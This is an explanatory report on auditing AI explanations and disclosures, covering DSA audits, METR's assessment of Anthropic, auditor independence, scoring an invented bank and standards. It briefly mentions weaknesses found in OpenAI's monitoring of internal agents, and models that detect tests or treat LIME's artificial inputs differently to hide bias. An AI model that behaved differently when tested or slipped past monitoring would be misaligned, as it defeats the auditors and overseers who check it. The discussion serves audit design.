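The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines how well the company has met its duties under the Act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out or why it will not. The company later publishes the audit but may remove confidential information.

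These auditors have a legal right to access relevant data and the company's premises, which researchers using sock-puppet accounts lack. They check several duties, including the one on recommender systems, but a general description is enough to satisfy that duty. An auditor could therefore give a positive opinion even if the platform's explanations of individual recommendations, such as TikTok's "Why this video", were often false.

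An auditor with this access could test those reasons with fairly little work. It could take a random sample of 300 occasions when the platform displayed "You commented on similar videos" and check whether each user had commented on anything beforehand. This would give an error rate for real users, which outside researchers could only estimate for their own test accounts. To establish whether the comments influenced the recommendation, the auditor would also have to rerun the recommender without them.

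### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Frontier developers have let some outsiders see much more than New York's hiring auditors usually do. The most detailed recent case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether anyone can explain a model's outputs, but it shows what an auditor with unusually good access can establish and how much of the evidence reaches the public.

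METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included training metrics, computing power by type of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Its evidence therefore came from records and interviews.

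METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

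Mowshowitz observes that with the released models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to maintain. An outsider limited to public models could have used sound methods and still reached the wrong conclusion.

METR also had to interpret the interviews with care. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher can set up experiments much faster and still have to wait for the results. Auditors should be just as cautious when they ask a bank's staff how well they understand their model.

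### What the public could see of the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for a developer worried about the pace of AI progress, but a company protecting a commercial lead would give the same reason, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

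METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Its main conclusions were not redacted, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, though METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR, which had not reached a conclusion on this, disclosed the change. Readers could not otherwise have known that the scope had shrunk.

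METR also compared Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August 2026, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

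The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and someone with only the public report would have found nothing wrong with this sentence. The private version also suggested that Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. That partly defends the public wording, but it does not justify leaving out how close the estimate was to 2. The auditor could measure the disclosure gap directly because it had both the public and private versions.

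In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed about a trigger for further precautions as well as about wording.

This was METR's second review of the same part of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. A repeat review lets an auditor see whether the company's evidence has improved.

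Even when an audit finds weaknesses, the auditors may not verify the fixes. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected production, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

### Who selects and pays the auditor

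| Audit | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who controls what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools in New York City | The employer | The employer | The employer posts a summary |
| Platforms under the Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The platform publishes the report and may remove confidential information |
| METR's assessment | METR and Anthropic agreed to the work | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | METR wrote the report, and Anthropic could redact it |
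| The city's enforcement in New York | The State Comptroller's own office did the work | The state | The Comptroller |

An auditor that depends on its client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and it can be lenient without falsifying any results. Gerchick and colleagues review earlier warnings about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the most acceptable result. Someone auditing explanations could choose the reference group for a feature attribution in the same way.

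The best evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent a second team to recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a letter gives the main reason for a refusal.

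METR avoids direct payment and relies on donations. Its *Updates* page reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it needs companies to give it access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Such disclosure helps readers judge the risk, but developers want to hire the same people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them.

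One proposal is to give independent verification bodies official standing. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and would have given some legal protection to developers whose models they certified. Official standing could give auditors stronger rights of access and a common set of tests. But if developers can choose which body certifies them, the bodies may compete by being lenient, and legal protection would make a lenient certificate more valuable.

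The Gujarat experiment suggests that audits would work better if a regulator kept a list of qualified auditors, assigned one to each company and paid them from a fund to which all the companies contribute. A second auditor could then repeat a random sample of the tests, and the share of results that changed would help show how reliable the auditors are. In New York, the reliability of the city's work became clear only when the state happened to re-examine it.

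A regulator could also receive what a company removes from the public report. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain the full METR assessment, but routine filing with a regulator would not depend on a political fight each time. The regulator could publish a short statement on whether the redacted evidence supported the auditor's conclusions, giving readers a second opinion on evidence they could not examine themselves.

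## Combining the measures to assess one organisation

An auditor with access to a bank's logs can check whether the bank answers requests, whether its answers are true and whether applicants can use them. The auditor then has to decide whether to report these results separately or combine them into one score. A single score is easier to compare, but it can hide the failures that hurt applicants most.

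### An invented bank

The figures in this example are invented. Auditors pick 200 refused applicants at random from a bank's records and, with the applicants' permission, request explanations in their names. The bank answers 150 requests within a month. Ninety of the answers concern the applicant's own case, and the other 60 are form letters. The auditors compare the 90 specific answers with the logs and find that the stated reason matches the logged decision in 60 of these answers. The 60 applicants who received a matching reason then each name a change that they think would have got them the loan. The auditors run each change through the model, and 45 of the changes lead to approval.

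| Step | Number | Share of previous step | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 200 | | 100% |
| Answered | 150 | 75% | 75% |
| About the actual case | 90 | 60% | 45% |
| Match the logged decision | 60 | 67% | 30% |
| Let the applicant name a change that works | 45 | 75% | 22.5% |

The overall rate is 45 ÷ 200, or 22.5 per cent. Another random sample of 200 would give a somewhat different figure, so the auditors should also report a 95 per cent interval. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

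(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.225, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the confidence interval runs from about 17 to 29 per cent. Halving its width would take roughly 800 requests. The interval does not cover other errors, such as a misread log or a difference between applicants who gave permission and those who refused.

A score for published policy could still give this bank full marks if its website promised reasons to every refused applicant, listed the main facts the model uses and explained how to appeal. Like the Stanford transparency index, such a score would measure what the bank published, not what it did. If the bank promised everyone a true and usable explanation, its disclosure gap is 77.5 percentage points.

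The separate steps also show the bank what to fix. 50 applicants got no reply, 60 got form letters, 30 got wrong reasons and 15 got letters they couldn't use. Suppose a second bank answers all 200 requests and discusses the actual case in 180 letters, but only 50 of those match the logs and 45 are usable. It also scores 22.5 per cent, but it gave 130 people a wrong reason, compared with 30 at the first bank.

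### Choices that move a combined score

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to scores that compare countries, describes a long dispute over combining measures. Supporters argue that a single figure attracts the attention of journalists and policymakers. Opponents would publish only the separate measures, because they consider the weights arbitrary. In one of the handbook's examples, a United Nations index of technology, Finland and Japan had similar totals (74 and 70) but quite different weaknesses. Finland scored only 19 for patents, while Japan scored 100 for patents and 21 for internet use.

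The OECD regards all weights as value judgements, including equal ones. Suppose a regulator scores the bank on ten items from its published policy and on the four rates in the third column of the table, all with equal weight. If the bank satisfies all ten policy items, it scores 91 per cent, because its policy makes up 71 per cent of the total weight. Giving more weight to the most reliable data could increase the policy's share further, since documents are easier to score consistently than people's understanding. A regulator could instead ask a panel that included refused applicants to divide 100 points among the measures. The OECD considers this method best for no more than 10 to 12 measures.

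An average also lets a good result make up for a bad one. The table below shows the bank's results under two rules, counting its published policy as one measure. The first rule requires an average of at least 70 per cent, and the second requires at least 70 per cent on every measure.

| Measure | Result | At least 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | 100% | Yes |
| Requests answered | 75% | Yes |
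| Answers about the actual case | 60% | No |
| Of those, answers that match the log | 67% | No |
| Of those, answers that are usable | 75% | Yes |
| Average of the five | 75% | Yes |

The bank passes under the first rule but fails under the second. It clearly fails on form letters, where the 95 per cent interval runs from about 52 to 67 per cent. Its result on the match with the logs is less certain, with an interval from 56 to 76 per cent. A regulator that used minimum thresholds would therefore have to decide in advance how to treat near misses.

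A geometric mean, which multiplies the five results and takes the fifth root, is a compromise. It gives the bank 74 per cent, almost the same as the ordinary average. If only eight of the 90 letters had matched the logs and six of those had been usable, the ordinary average would fall to 64 per cent, the geometric mean to 50 per cent, and the share of applicants with a true and usable explanation to 3 per cent. The geometric mean gives the bank more reason to fix its worst result, but it still lets the other results compensate. The OECD recommends other methods where a gain on one measure should not offset a loss on another, and a loss of truth should not be offset in this way.

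Decisions also differ in what is at stake. Suppose half the requests concern overdrafts and half concern mortgages, and that 40 of the 45 good explanations went to overdraft applicants. If a mortgage counts four times as much as an overdraft, the overall score falls from 22.5 to 12 per cent. Reporting 40 per cent for overdrafts and 5 per cent for mortgages avoids choosing a weight and is far more informative for a mortgage applicant.

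Leaving out the unanswered requests would raise the score from 22.5 to 30 per cent (45 of 150) and would reward the bank for not replying. If the bank had sent nothing to the 60 people who got form letters, its score on this basis would be 50 per cent (45 of 90), even though none of its other letters would be any better. Unanswered requests should therefore count as failures, except where the auditors can show that the bank never received them.

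The OECD advises testing how much a score changes under other reasonable choices. The same 200 requests have already produced figures of 22.5, 30, 75 and 91 per cent, depending on the calculation. An auditor who publishes only one of these figures should at least publish the counts, so that readers can calculate the others.

### What the standards offer

Standards could settle some of these choices in advance. The main candidates are ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025); ISO/IEC TS 6254, a specification on explainability; IEEE 7001 (2022); and the four principles that Phillips and colleagues wrote for NIST.

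| Document | What it offers | Measurable threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Common terms for information about a system, its models, its data and its context | No, a vocabulary |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Definitions, descriptions of explanation methods and guidance on when they apply | No, a vocabulary with guidance |
| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for five groups of people | Yes, but for whether a feature exists, not how well it works |
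| NIST's four principles | Four properties that an explainable system should have | No, a vocabulary |

ISO and IEC intend ISO/IEC 12792 partly as a basis for later industry and regional standards, and it is already a European standard. A bank and its software supplier could use it to agree on what information the supplier must hand over. TS 6254 includes a section on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, but it is meant to describe methods and guide their use, not to set a pass mark.

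IEEE 7001 comes closest to setting a threshold. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft's levels for the users of a robot. Level 1 requires a manual, and level 2 requires an interactive version of it. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if…?" The draft defined no level 5 for users. In the loan example, a level 3 system would give the reason for a refusal, and a level 4 system would let the applicant see what the decision would be with an income of £45,000.

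A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a manual for users could be enough. The draft sets no level for loans because an ethical risk assessment guides the choice of level for each use. Winfield and colleagues consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want a level reported for every group. They give a fictional robot teddy bear levels 1 and 2 for users, 1 for the general public, and 2 each for safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Reporting a level for each group instead of a total would suit the bank too.

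The draft defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a decision, so a false explanation should not count. But it assigns each level by checking whether a feature is present, and it sets no minimum share of explanations that must be true. The draft also has no separate group for the people a system makes decisions about, and while the bank's loan officer is plainly a user, the refused applicant may not be.

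Phillips and colleagues' principles require that a system give explanations, that these be clear and accurate, and that the system work only within the limits of its design and confidence. The principle that an explanation must exist sets no standard of quality, and in 2021 researchers were still developing ways to measure how accurate explanations are. The bank example has no measure of whether the model stays within its limits. Auditors could add one by counting how many highly unusual applications the model refers to staff instead of scoring.

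Sovrano and colleagues proposed conditions for any explainability metric used under the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. Such a metric should help people assess risks to their rights, work for every kind of AI system, suit different audiences, be accessible and give reproducible results. Tests with people are hard to reproduce exactly, but fixed tasks, random samples and published intervals would make them easier to reproduce. Access to the standards is uneven. ISO/IEC 12792 costs 181 Swiss francs and ISO/IEC TS 6254 costs 204, while IEEE offers 7001 through a free-access programme.

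### What people inside organisations report

The bank example assumes that someone at the bank is trying to write explanations for applicants. Research inside organisations suggests that this is often not a priority. For *AI Transparency in Practice*, a Mozilla study, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and interviewed seven more. When they asked what the people affected by a system currently receive, the only answer was that such a person "in general cannot debug a system", which does not describe any explanation.

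A blank answer does not prove that an organisation provides nothing, and only 19 people finished the 48-question survey. But the researchers sought out builders who work on transparency, so the average company may well do less. Other answers are consistent with this. Respondents worked on transparency mainly to debug and improve their models, and legal compliance and audits were their least common motives. None of the 19 who answered a question about explanation tools fully trusted the results, and 63 per cent distrusted them. One builder said management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. The survey is from March 2023, before the AI Act became law, so motives may have changed.

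Two newer studies suggest that they have not changed much. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. About 59 per cent wanted to increase trust and 53 per cent to debug a model, while only three people (9 per cent) mentioned compliance with regulations. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) interviewed engineers who build news recommendation systems and found that no organisation explicitly used explainability tools. Three had dashboards for their own staff. Some engineers doubted that readers wanted explanations, although four were open to offering them in future. News recommendations have lower stakes than loans, so banks may take more care.

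Developers who are willing to explain their systems can also fail to do so clearly. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes an experiment in which developers designed explanations for end users. The researchers judged 88 per cent of the solutions likely to be inscrutable to anyone without expertise in machine learning. Some developers presented SHAP outputs without labels, and others used terms such as "confusion matrix". The exact figure is uncertain because the researchers did not test the explanations on users. Still, a law that merely requires an explanation could easily produce more explanations like these.

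### Meeting a target without better explanations

Once a regulator publishes a target, organisations have a reason to raise their score in the easiest way. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim for it. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky give the example of online advertising, where systems optimised for clicks can end up spreading clickbait. Each measure in the bank example has its own shortcut to a higher score.

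| Measure | Cheap way to raise it | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | Send everyone a form letter | Count only answers about the actual case |
| Answers about the actual case | Insert the applicant's income into a standard paragraph | Check that the stated fact lowered the score |
| Match with the log | Name a true but minor reason | Require the reasons with the largest effects, calculated by a method the regulator has fixed |
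| Usable change | Suggest an income of £500,000 | Count only changes within a realistic range |

A model can also detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions tests. Phillips and colleagues review research on systems that treat real cases differently from the artificial ones LIME creates, so LIME's explanation can hide a bias in the real decisions. Auditors can reduce this risk by testing the model on real past applications and changing only one or two facts at a time, so that the altered files still look ordinary.

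Unannounced requests are the best defence against special treatment. If the bank knows which 200 letters will count, it can have its best staff write them. The auditors should therefore send the requests through the normal channel, spread them over several months and let applicants use their own wording. They can also test whether advance notice improves the explanations by announcing a second set of 200 requests. If the bank gave good explanations to 45 per cent of the announced group and 22.5 per cent of the unannounced group, the gap of 22.5 points would be far larger than the nine or so that chance could plausibly produce.

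The auditors should draw new applicants each year and vary the kinds of loan and the facts they alter, or the bank may improve only the letters it expects them to read. But changing the sample makes results harder to compare. If the score rose from 22.5 to 29 per cent, the bank might have improved, the new cases might have been easier, or the rise might be chance. Auditors could keep the same mix of loans and tasks for half the requests and vary the rest. If scores improved only on the fixed half, that would suggest the bank had tailored its letters to the test.
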